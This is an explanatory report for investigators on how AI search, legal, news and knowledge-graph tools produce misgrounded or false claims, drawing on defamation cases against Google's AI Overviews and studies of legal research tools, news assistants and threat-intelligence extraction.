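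Wolf River says it lost customers because of the Overviews. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025. According to the blog, the case is stronger than earlier ones of its kind because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial loss. In the last known ruling, a procedural one in January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court.

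A regional court in Munich ruled on a similar error on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Users who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam" received an Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps. The court found that nobody had accused the publishers of such conduct and that the Overview had confused them with other companies. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI output blindly. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this argument because the Overview was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, reported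 for Reuters in June that the company would appeal, so the judgment was not yet final.

In both cases the search terms already implied wrongdoing. Google's autocomplete suggested "lawsuit" after Wolf River's name and "scam" after the publishers' names, and the Overviews then supplied details to match. Investigators checking a new supplier also usually search for its name alongside words such as "fraud" or "convicted". Pages about other firms' misconduct match such a search well, even if they never mention the supplier.

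James Keene's lawsuit against Google concerns a possible confusion between two people in the same story. Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatised his attempt to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison and draw a confession from him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) sets out his allegations. He says that in May 2025 Google cited Wikipedia in stating that he was serving life without parole, and later stated that he was serving life for the murders of three women. According to Keene, the Wikipedia article contained no such claim about a life sentence. Google may have given him the suspected killer's record because the two names occur together in almost everything written about the case.

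Keene also alleges that Google apologised privately for an unknown error, but that in June 2026, after more than a year of complaints, an Overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence, this time naming a town in North Carolina. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. His claims remain unproven, and Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google to the new complaint by the following day.

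## What searching for documents fixes and what it leaves

ChatGPT stopped producing the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it could search the web, but Google's AI Overview linked Wolf River Electric to a lawsuit that involved another firm, even though it had search results. In tests of legal research tools and news assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, many of the incorrect answers cited real sources.

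### From a question to a cited answer

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into two steps, retrieval and generation. In retrieval, a lexical search looks for documents that share words with the user's question. A semantic search turns the question and the documents into vectors, called embeddings, and looks for the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's, so a question about a "freight company" can find a page that mentions only a "haulier". Software then filters and ranks the results and gives the best ones, or excerpts from them, to the model along with the question. In generation, the model writes an answer from this material and usually cites it.

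Searching for documents helps most with rare facts, which models recall worst, because a search can find an obscure register entry as easily as a famous one if the collection contains it.

Often the collection does not contain the answer. Suppose a journalist in Aldermouth asks whether Helen Pryce has declared an interest in Tarn Freight, but the council keeps its register of interests on paper, so the search can't reach it. The search will probably still return something, because a ranking by similarity always has a top result. It might be a declaration by another Helen Pryce, a parish clerk in a different county who owns shares in a haulage firm. That document matches the name and subject of the question, so a model has little basis for recognising that it concerns somebody else.

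Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, but Luther was the plaintiff, William Luther, and a different judge wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched this short order to the query because it contains the plaintiff's surname and uses the word "judge" nine times.

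A search can also fail because the software looks for the wrong issue. One test question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, as the airline had requested. Ask Practical Law AI, another legal tool, retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on negligence law, but the tool had apparently searched without first identifying that issue.

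A search can find a document on the right subject that is out of date, and the model may present it as current. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes an answer from Microsoft's Copilot that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The source was a BBC article from 2006.

Even when a search finds a suitable passage, a model can attribute a claim in it to the wrong source. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which owned the game. Similarly, a model reading a police file could present a suspect's account as the investigating officer's conclusion.

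What a model learned in training still affects its answer after a search. Magesh and colleagues warn that a model may have seen so much text about a general rule in training that it follows the rule even when the retrieved passage describes an exception. A model can also use what it learned in training to fill gaps in the search results. In May 2025 ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis, who had died in April, was the current pope. Its next sentence, about his election in 2013, cited Wikipedia's article about Yle, which did not contain the claim. The detail about his election therefore probably came from training.

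Guessing an error's origin from the answer alone is risky. For example, Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. This looks like a fabrication, but Magesh and colleagues think the tool took the statement from a 1996 court decision that its search had returned and wrongly attributed it to the rules.

Citation features can also hide errors. The researchers noticed that Westlaw's tool several times stated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad sources out of the answer removes the citation that would have exposed the error.

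### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested how often such errors occur in products advertised as avoiding hallucinations. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not select questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 concerned points of law that differ between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.

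The team put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practical guides by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also put them to GPT-4 without search. They ran the Westlaw queries in late May 2024 and the others in March and April, and graded every answer by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85 per cent.

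An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. Answering "yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which decided the matter, is accurate. Answering "yes" and citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, is a hallucination even though "yes" is correct. Answering "yes" without a citation is incomplete, as is refusing to answer.

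| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

(The last column can be calculated from the others.) GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three tools. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated less partly because they answered fewer questions. Their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also be unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and didn't tell the legal tools the same.

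Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but a lawyer would find them very different to use. Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer or gave an incomplete answer, largely because its collection lacks cases and statutes. Nearly half of its remaining answers were wrong. A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers also know what share of questions the tool answered.

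Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and the researchers suggest that longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. Length can explain only part of the difference in hallucination rates. If every word carried the same risk of error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17 to about 26 per cent, still well below Westlaw's 33.

The tools list the documents they retrieved, so the team could compare those documents with the answers and look for likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had several causes.

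| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed mainly because its searches missed the right documents. Westlaw's tool failed mainly by misinterpreting its search results, which often looked relevant, and in several cases it stated the opposite of what the court had decided. A better language model should reduce these misinterpretations, but it would help less when the search misses the right document, unless it also improved the queries.

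The small share of errors from false premises is surprising, given how readily Google's AI Overviews supplied details to match a search for a firm's name and "scam". Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user. Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer such questions, but the Magesh and colleagues preprint includes an exception from a trial run before the main test. Asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the tool answered that she wanted to protect copyright owners from unauthorised imports. She had joined the majority, and the explanation appears to come from an unrelated copyright case. The test included only 22 questions of this type, many of them plainly absurd, so it shows little about how the tools handle a question whose false premise sounds reasonable, such as "When did Helen Pryce's brother join Tarn Freight?"

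The study has two limits for investigators. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, and they do not claim that a lawyer would see the same percentages in ordinary work. They also judged answers against the law as it stands, but note that when a tool summarises documents, it would matter more whether the output matches what the user supplied. A summary that correctly repeated a mistaken witness statement would match the source even though it would not be factually accurate.

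### The companies' objections and the newer products

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the company called this a misuse of a product not meant for such research. The objection was fair, but the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. When it later granted access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

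A more lasting dispute is over what counts as a hallucination. Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate and that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document. Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", explaining that invented case names and statutes had become uncommon.

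Both companies may be right about fabrication, but neither claim covers misgrounding. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would meet LexisNexis's standard. They consider a real but unsuitable source potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because the reader has to open it, understand it and compare it with the claim to find the error.

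The figures describe products from 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool that April, after most of the testing, and both companies have since released successors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) identifies these as Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), and advises caution in applying the old results to them. It also repeats another blog's criticism that the companies answered the study with unpublished internal data.

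There is much less evidence on the successors. In April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations from real authorities in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. Misgrounding can therefore still happen with the newer product, but we can't tell from one brief how often, and the products may well have improved a great deal since 2024.

### News assistants with web search

Investigators also use general assistants that search the open web, where nobody has vetted the documents. The EBU and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to each assistant, in 14 languages, and their journalists graded 2,709 answers. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

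The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and at least a minor one in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. The sourcing figure includes missing attributions as well as misgrounding, according to the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025).

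Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 37 per cent for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity. Most of the gap came from sourcing, which was a significant problem in 72 per cent of answers from Gemini, 24 per cent from ChatGPT and 15 per cent each from Copilot and Perplexity. All four had significant accuracy problems at nearly the same rate, between 18 and 22 per cent, so among these assistants better sourcing did not go with noticeably fewer factual errors.

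Quotations matter especially to anyone compiling evidence. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted somebody directly, 12 per cent had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20 per cent for Gemini and 4 per cent for Copilot, which quoted least. Perplexity answered a question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham with a list headed "Key Quotes". One entry reworded a union leader's real statement. Another, attributed to an unnamed council spokesperson, was not in the source cited for it, and the BBC could not find it anywhere else.

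A small mistake in the order of events can change what an answer implies about someone's conduct. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in prison in Britain before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new inquiry began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who graded the answer considered it unfair to the police. The order of events was the only error in the sentence, which named real people and organisations and cited a genuine, relevant source.

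The assistants did worst on matters that had changed quickly or involved several actors. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle's reviewers noticed that the assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. The same problem could occur with a case file that grows over months, as later statements correct earlier ones.

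Searching also seems to make assistants more likely to answer. They refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, which included extra questions from individual broadcasters. The EBU and BBC also cite tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information in the news. In those tests, the share of questions that chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted live web search, and false answers became more common. Search results give a model something to write about even if none of them answers the question.

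The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of its own answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. The BBC also used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, so the two rounds are not directly comparable.

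The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, since they want AI companies to give their journalism more prominence and are pressing regulators to act. Asking for one broadcaster's material may also have increased the sourcing problems, because an assistant that found nothing suitable there could have cited something unsuitable instead. These concerns matter less for the altered quotations and wrong dates, which anyone can check against the source.

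Newer figures have been slow to replace the October 2025 results, which *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited in July 2026 in its report on the EBU's campaign. By then the share of people using chatbots for news had reached 10 per cent in the Reuters Institute's annual survey. The October results describe mid-2025 versions of the assistants, so they can't be taken as error rates for current ones.

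### When an agent runs out of evidence

Both studies tested tools that give one answer to one question. Search agents and deep-research tools plan a series of searches, read the results and decide what to look for next, before writing a longer report. The extra steps give them more chances to find a missing record, but also to make mistakes. If a task had six stages, each right 95 per cent of the time, and no stage caught an earlier mistake, all six would be right only about 74 per cent of the time.

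*Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (Robin Dimyanoglu, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a system for intelligence analysis, including work on cyber threats. Dimyanoglu wanted to automate structured analytical techniques, methods that make analysts list competing explanations and test their assumptions. These methods take trained people a long time, which private firms rarely have.

He gave each stage of the work to a separate agent. One interviewed the client and settled the question, and a second chose sources from a database that gave each source a trust score. A third collected the material and had to copy passages word for word without interpreting them. It was not given the question, so that it could not favour evidence for a particular answer. If the chosen sources contained nothing useful, it could search the open web but had to mark the results as unverified. A coordinator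 then assigned analyst agents, which proposed scenarios, tried to refute them and could request more material. The last agent wrote the report.

The system is designed to prevent many of the errors found in the legal and news tests. Verbatim copying should prevent altered quotations, and the trust scores stay with the information up to the final analysis. Dimyanoglu still concluded that the system did not work.

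The safeguards apply only to information that arrives through the collector. An analyst agent can also recall information from its language model's parameters, and that information has no source, trust score or "unverified" mark. Suppose the agent has to decide which group carried out a cyberattack, and the collected material does not settle the question. If the model was trained on many articles linking a similar attack to one group, the agent can name that group without any evidence from the new case. The answer may be right, but the client would take it for an independent finding when it only repeats what others have published.

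The system was one person's weekend project, so its failure is weak evidence about what other designs or models could do. In any such system, it is hard to tell whether an agent recalled a conclusion from memory or read too much into slight evidence, since either way the conclusion goes beyond the documents. One way to tell would be to change a well-known fact in the collected material, such as by swapping the names of two groups, and run the agents again. An agent that still named the original group would be relying on memory.

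Recall of this kind would be harder to notice in intelligence work than in answers about the news. Most readers notice the mistake when an assistant names a dead pope as the current one, but a client who commissions an analysis of an unknown attacker usually has no answer to compare it with.

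## How false links between people, firms and events arise

An investigator who wants to know who profited from a contract usually has to combine several documents. Many investigators use a link chart, which shows people, firms, accounts and events as points and the relations between them as lines. A knowledge graph is a link chart that software can search. Its points are called nodes, and each line is a triple such as (Aldermouth Council, paid, Tarn Freight Ltd). A language model can turn thousands of pages into a graph, but a line based on a guess looks the same as one based on a register entry.

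### How software builds a link chart

*LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) describes a system that builds graphs from US court documents about human smuggling. A language model goes through each document in short pieces and lists the names, along with descriptions such as "the driver". It then makes a table that matches descriptions to full names, and uses the table to rewrite the text with full names. Next, it extracts triples from the rewritten text. Finally, ordinary software merges nodes that have exactly the same name and type.

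Descriptions can be hard to match to names. In these documents, "the driver" can mean a detained defendant in one sentence and a patrol agent in another. If the model treats them as one person, the graph attributes the agent's actions to the defendant. Models also tend to match a plural such as "the defendants" to a single person named nearby. The instructions in LINK-KG allow the model to match a plural only if the text names everyone it refers to.

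Software can merge too few nodes or too many. If "Tarn Freight Ltd" in the register and "Tarn Freight" in the email remain separate nodes, no chain leads from Martin Pryce to the invoice. Such duplicates are common. In *CORE-KG* (2025), which describes an earlier system for smuggling cases, 30 per cent of the nodes in the baseline graphs were redundant, and matching descriptions to names reduced this to 20 per cent. Meher and colleagues report 45 per cent less duplication than the systems they compared theirs with. But these figures do not count false merges, so a system that merged too readily would score well on them.

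Wrongly merging two people can make one of them look like a suspect. Suppose the journalist adds a declaration by the other Helen Pryce, the parish clerk who owns shares in Fell Haulage. The model correctly extracts (Helen Pryce, shareholder in, Fell Haulage) from the declaration and (Helen Pryce, procurement officer at, Aldermouth Council) from the email. Because the names and types match, the software merges the two women. The chart now shows an officer who handles the council's haulage invoices and owns part of a haulage firm. Both triples match their sources, so even tracing each link to a quotation would not catch the error.

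A model can also reverse a relation. The payment record supports (Aldermouth Council, paid, Tarn Freight Ltd). A later email might mention "the Tarn Freight payment", which doesn't specify who paid. If the model extracts (Tarn Freight Ltd, paid, Aldermouth Council), the names, sum and date are still correct, but the chart shows a contractor giving money to the council that hires it, which looks like a bribe.

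The third common error is to record two names as associated because they appear in the same text. The *Aldermouth Gazette* item names both Owen Tate and Tarn Freight, so a model told to list every relation might add (Owen Tate, associated with, Tarn Freight Ltd). Tate was criticising how the firm got its work. Almost any connection can count as "associated with", and someone who sees only the chart will probably assume he has a business interest in the firm.

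*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a false link that GPT-5 drew from a Microsoft security bulletin. The bulletin listed many software vulnerabilities, and a separate threat report cited one of them. GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all of them in the same campaign. The researchers propose rejecting any link supported only by two names occurring together. This rule, together with other instructions and stricter filtering of the retrieved text, reduced the share of cases with such errors from 4.6 to 1.1 per cent in general-purpose models.

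A correct link can also become misleading because a triple has no place for dates or conditions. If Martin Pryce resigned as director in 2025, the undated triple (Martin Pryce, director of, Tarn Freight Ltd) would still connect him to payments made in 2026. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE-KG, which attaches such conditions to each link. In a test on facts taken from 25 articles, removing the conditions lowered the share of facts that its graphs supported from 91.4 to 82.4 per cent. Removing any of the other three components tested made less difference.

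### How often extracted links are wrong

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest audit of triples. The triples came from a research agent that stores what it reads as a graph and searches the web to fill gaps in it. The researchers analysed all 6,014 triples that the agent extracted in the first round of 100 research tasks and classed 2.40 per cent, or about 144, as faulty.

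| Fault | Share of all triples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the evidence but not directly stated in it | 1.48% | 89 |
| No basis in the evidence | 0.65% | 39 |
| Direction or meaning distorted | 0.27% | 16 |

In one distorted triple, the misrepresentation of LGBTQ+ people in Middle Eastern and North African media "exacerbates" legal barriers for transgender people. This reversed cause and effect, and the agent changed the relation to "results from" after it found more evidence. Only seven faulty triples influenced a search before the agent corrected them. An investigator with a fixed case file doesn't get this kind of correction, because no new documents come in that could contradict the graph.

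The audit probably understates the errors that would matter in an investigation. Shi and colleagues do not say whether people or a model judged the triples. The triples were checked against extracts and summaries that a model had made from web pages, so a triple that repeated a mistake in a summary would count as correct. The finished reports were also much less reliable than the graph. When GPT-5 wrote them, only 58 per cent of the citations supported their claims. The researchers blame this mainly on claims that combine several sources, because no single citation can support such a claim.

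Abolhasani and colleagues checked fewer links but in more detail. They took 32 links connected with facts that the TRACE-KG graph had supported and 32 connected with facts it had not, and compared each link's subject, type and object with the cited passage by hand. The table shows how many links in each group were fully supported.

| Part of the triple | Graph supported the fact | Graph failed to support the fact |
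|---|---|---|
| Subject | 30 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Type of link | 28 of 32 | 23 of 32 |
| Object | 30 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| All parts | 88 of 96 (91.7%) | 77 of 96 (80.2%) |

No parts were invented in facts that the graph supported. Of the 96 parts in facts it failed to support, four were invented, six were distorted and nine were too general, so most of the faults came from misstating something in the source. The type of link was wrong more often than either of the names it joined.

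At least four of the 32 links (12.5 per cent) in the better group had some fault, about five times the rate Shi and colleagues found. The samples are too small and the systems too different for a close comparison, and much of the gap may come from definitions. Abolhasani and colleagues counted a link as faulty even if it was only vaguer than its source, a category Shi and colleagues did not use.

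They also checked 249 decisions about merging, editing or keeping entities in three technical standards on asset management. Eleven decisions, or 4.4 per cent, merged different entities, and 16 changed an entity incorrectly. In a separate sample of 120 entities, nine had duplicates that the system had missed. Because the 249 decisions include those that left an entity alone, the error rate among merges alone must be higher than 4.4 per cent. The check also didn't measure how often the system would merge two people with the same name, because technical standards don't contain such cases.

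Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, tested material closer to police work. They used the contents of a phone from a forensics competition about a staged car theft, so they could compare the results with known answers. GPT-4 went through 2,000 database rows and picked out 42 items, such as email addresses and search terms, and 40 of them were correct. After merging, 24 of 26 records and 68 of 72 links between items were correct. The reported recall of 100 per cent is based on an assumption that GPT-4 missed nothing.

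Two of the five links between an email address and an app were false, as were two of the 24 between a time and an app. All 43 links of the other nine kinds were right. In one case GPT-4 linked an email address to Twitter because the two occurred together, although no log confirmed the connection. Yet the researchers accepted a link between the same address and the time of an interaction on Twitter. It could therefore be hard to say which links were right even with known answers, which a real investigation would not have.

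### What a small error rate does to a chain

An error rate of 2.4 per cent sounds low, but investigators often draw conclusions from several links in a row. If each link has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that a chain of n links contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For three links at 2.4 per cent, this is 1 − 0.976³, or about 7 per cent. The table also includes results for the triples with no basis in the evidence and for the links in the phone study.

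| Error rate per link | Three-link chain | Five-link chain | Expected bad links in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65% (no basis in the evidence) | 1.9% | 3.2% | 65 |
| 2.4% (all faulty triples) | 7.0% | 11.4% | 240 |
| 5.6% (phone study) | 15.8% | 24.9% | 556 |

Errors are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in one badly scanned document or, as in the phone study, in one kind of link. On average, clustering makes a chain less likely to be wrong. If 2.4 per cent of links are wrong, at most 7.2 per cent of three-link chains can be wrong, and only if no chain contains two errors. If every wrong chain had errors in all three links, 2.4 per cent of chains would be wrong.

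Investigators search for unusual connections, and false links produce many of those. Suppose a graph of 10,000 links contains six real cases of an official who owns part of a supplier, and six of its 240 false links appear to show the same thing. Half the conflicts of interest that an analyst finds will then be false, even though 97.6 per cent of the links in the graph are correct.

False merges make this worse without raising the error rate. If each of the two Helen Pryces has 20 links, the merged node has 40, and each link agrees with its source. But the merge also creates 400 false two-link chains, because it connects each of the clerk's 20 contacts to each of the officer's 20 through a person who does not exist. An audit that compared triples with their sources would find no errors.

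Errors also carry over into later conclusions. Meng and colleagues give the example of the 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program. An early mistake hid the specific vulnerability. The model then attributed the attack to a group called Silence because of the Truebot malware, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. It also underestimated how far the attack would spread to other organisations.

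### Linking an attack to an attacker

Analysts investigating a cyberattack especially want to know which group carried it out. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 could extract four pieces of information from each of 350 real reports about attacks by known groups. Precision here is the share of extracted answers that were right.

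| What the model had to extract | Precision across the three models |
|---|---|
| The group responsible | 87–89% |
| The campaign (the group and the start date) | 72–77% |
| The software vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% |
| The method of attack, such as a deceptive email | 53–68% |

The models found 87 to 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities but added many wrong ones. Mezzi and colleagues explain that a report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other methods the same group used elsewhere. These groups and methods are real, but a model can easily attach them to the wrong attack.

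Earlier studies reported better results partly because they used shorter texts. Several tested models on sentences or paragraphs of about 20 to 100 words and reported precision of 83 to 89 per cent. The reports here averaged 3,009 words, and overall precision was 76 per cent. A short paragraph about one attack contains few other groups that a model could confuse with the right one. Investigators whose case files contain long reports should therefore be wary of products tested only on short extracts.

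The models did far worse without a report. When they had only a group's name and a short description, 10 to 21 per cent of the vulnerabilities they listed were right. They named the group's country correctly 70 to 78 per cent of the time, perhaps because few countries are plausible.

The models' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence in an extracted campaign, calculated from the probabilities of its tokens, differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. Training it further on similar reports increased the gap to 48 points. Such training also lowered GPT-4o's precision on groups from 87 to 68 per cent, but raised Gemini's precision on methods of attack from 68 to 89 per cent.

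Mezzi and colleagues also criticise the models for inconsistent answers, but extraction precision varied by only about two percentage points over ten identical runs. Many of the errors probably recur each time, so an analyst could not rely on repeating the question to expose them.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra security training on a test based on the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. Precision ranged from 69 to 88 per cent when the models copied out technical traces of an attack, such as web addresses and file hashes (strings that identify a file). Precision fell to between 18 and 35 per cent when they had to match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques, and they found at most 23 per cent of the techniques that experts had identified.

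A model can copy a string accurately but misunderstand what it is. One model took a commit ID, which identifies a version of a program's source code, from an article and reported it as the hash of a malicious file. Searching the article for the string would not have revealed the error, because the article did contain it. An analyst who trusted the label would have looked for malware that wasn't there.

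Chen and colleagues also had the models explain who was behind each incident and how it had happened. All four scored higher for accuracy on "how" than on "who". GPT-4o got 3.5 out of 5 for how and 1.5 for who, and o3-mini got 4.6 and 3.7. Another model marked the answers, after the researchers had adjusted it until it agreed with experts more than 95 per cent of the time. A model can therefore give a detailed and accurate account of an attack but be much less reliable in naming the attacker.

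Newer models' accuracy still varies between tasks. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 identified the right group 89 per cent of the time, the right campaign 71 per cent and the right vulnerability 65 per cent. These tests used different material from Mezzi and colleagues' tests, so the similarity between their results may be partly a coincidence. All the models in these studies are more than a year old. The percentages may well have improved since, but the reasons some links are harder to identify than others should change more slowly.

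### Why the error rates differ so much

Some of these tests found errors in about 2 per cent of answers and others in more than 80 per cent, largely because the tasks differed. The agent that Shi and colleagues audited could choose which triples to extract, so it could leave out anything unclear. The models in the cyber tests had to fill in particular details for every report, even where the report was ambiguous. An investigator who asks "Who controls this company?" is likewise asking the model to fill in a particular detail.

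The amount of inference a task requires also matters. To extract a file hash, the model only has to recognise it in the text and copy it. To match behaviour to a catalogue, the model has to work out what the attackers did, know how the catalogue divides up techniques and choose among similar entries. Answers with several parts are harder still, because every part has to be right. The models Mezzi and colleagues tested did worse on campaigns than on groups because a campaign required the right start date as well as the right group.

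The studies also used different standards of comparison. Shi and colleagues checked whether a triple matched the evidence the agent had collected. The phone study and the cyber tests compared answers with solutions or expert labels, so an answer could be marked wrong even if some passage seemed to support it.

Investigators cannot apply a low error rate for extracted triples to every line on a chart. In the Aldermouth file, the company register lists who directs Tarn Freight, and a model only has to copy it. The file contains no statement that Helen Pryce favoured the firm, so a model would have to infer that link from an invoice, a payment and a surname. None of the triple audits measured how often such an inference is right.

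## How evidence becomes an overstated finding

A draft can name only real people and cite only genuine documents, and still claim more than those documents support. Four versions of this error are easy to make with the Aldermouth file.

| What the file supports | Overstated version | What the draft added |
|---|---|---|
| Councillor Tate said that the council gave Tarn Freight the work without inviting other bids. | The council gave Tarn Freight the work without inviting other bids. | Certainty, by dropping the speaker |
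| Helen Pryce asked the accounts team to pay the invoice that week. | Helen Pryce rushed the payment through to help the firm. | A motive |
| Tarn Freight dates from February 2023, and the council paid it in June 2024. | The council gave the new company its haulage work in 2023. | An event that fills a gap in the timeline |
| The payment reference contains a surname that the officer and the director share. | The payment record shows that Helen Pryce had a stake in the firm. | A conclusion in place of a suspicion |

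All four go beyond the evidence, and a search for names would catch none of them. They also make the draft read better, because readers want a report to explain why people acted and what happened in between.

### Errors in answers about a 300-document file

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, looked for such errors in answers about the kind of file a reporter might assemble. They collected 300 documents on the lawsuits and policy disputes over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five questions, from a very broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a very specific one about the arguments in a single court case, which asked for testimony, data and page numbers. They put each question to three tools, using random samples of 10 and 100 documents and the full set of 300.

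The tools were ChatGPT with GPT-5, tested in August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, both tested in July. The paper does not name the model inside NotebookLM. Gemini received the full text of the documents, about 923,000 tokens for the whole set. ChatGPT and NotebookLM used retrieval, and NotebookLM cited the passages it drew on. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave only ten answers. One researcher checked every answer sentence by sentence and recorded the type and severity of each error.

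| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number of hallucinations in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

(The paper's results section swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, which leaves the percentages unchanged. The table follows the methods section, whose counts imply 36 hallucinations in all. That fits the paper's statement that the five most serious ones made up 14 per cent.)

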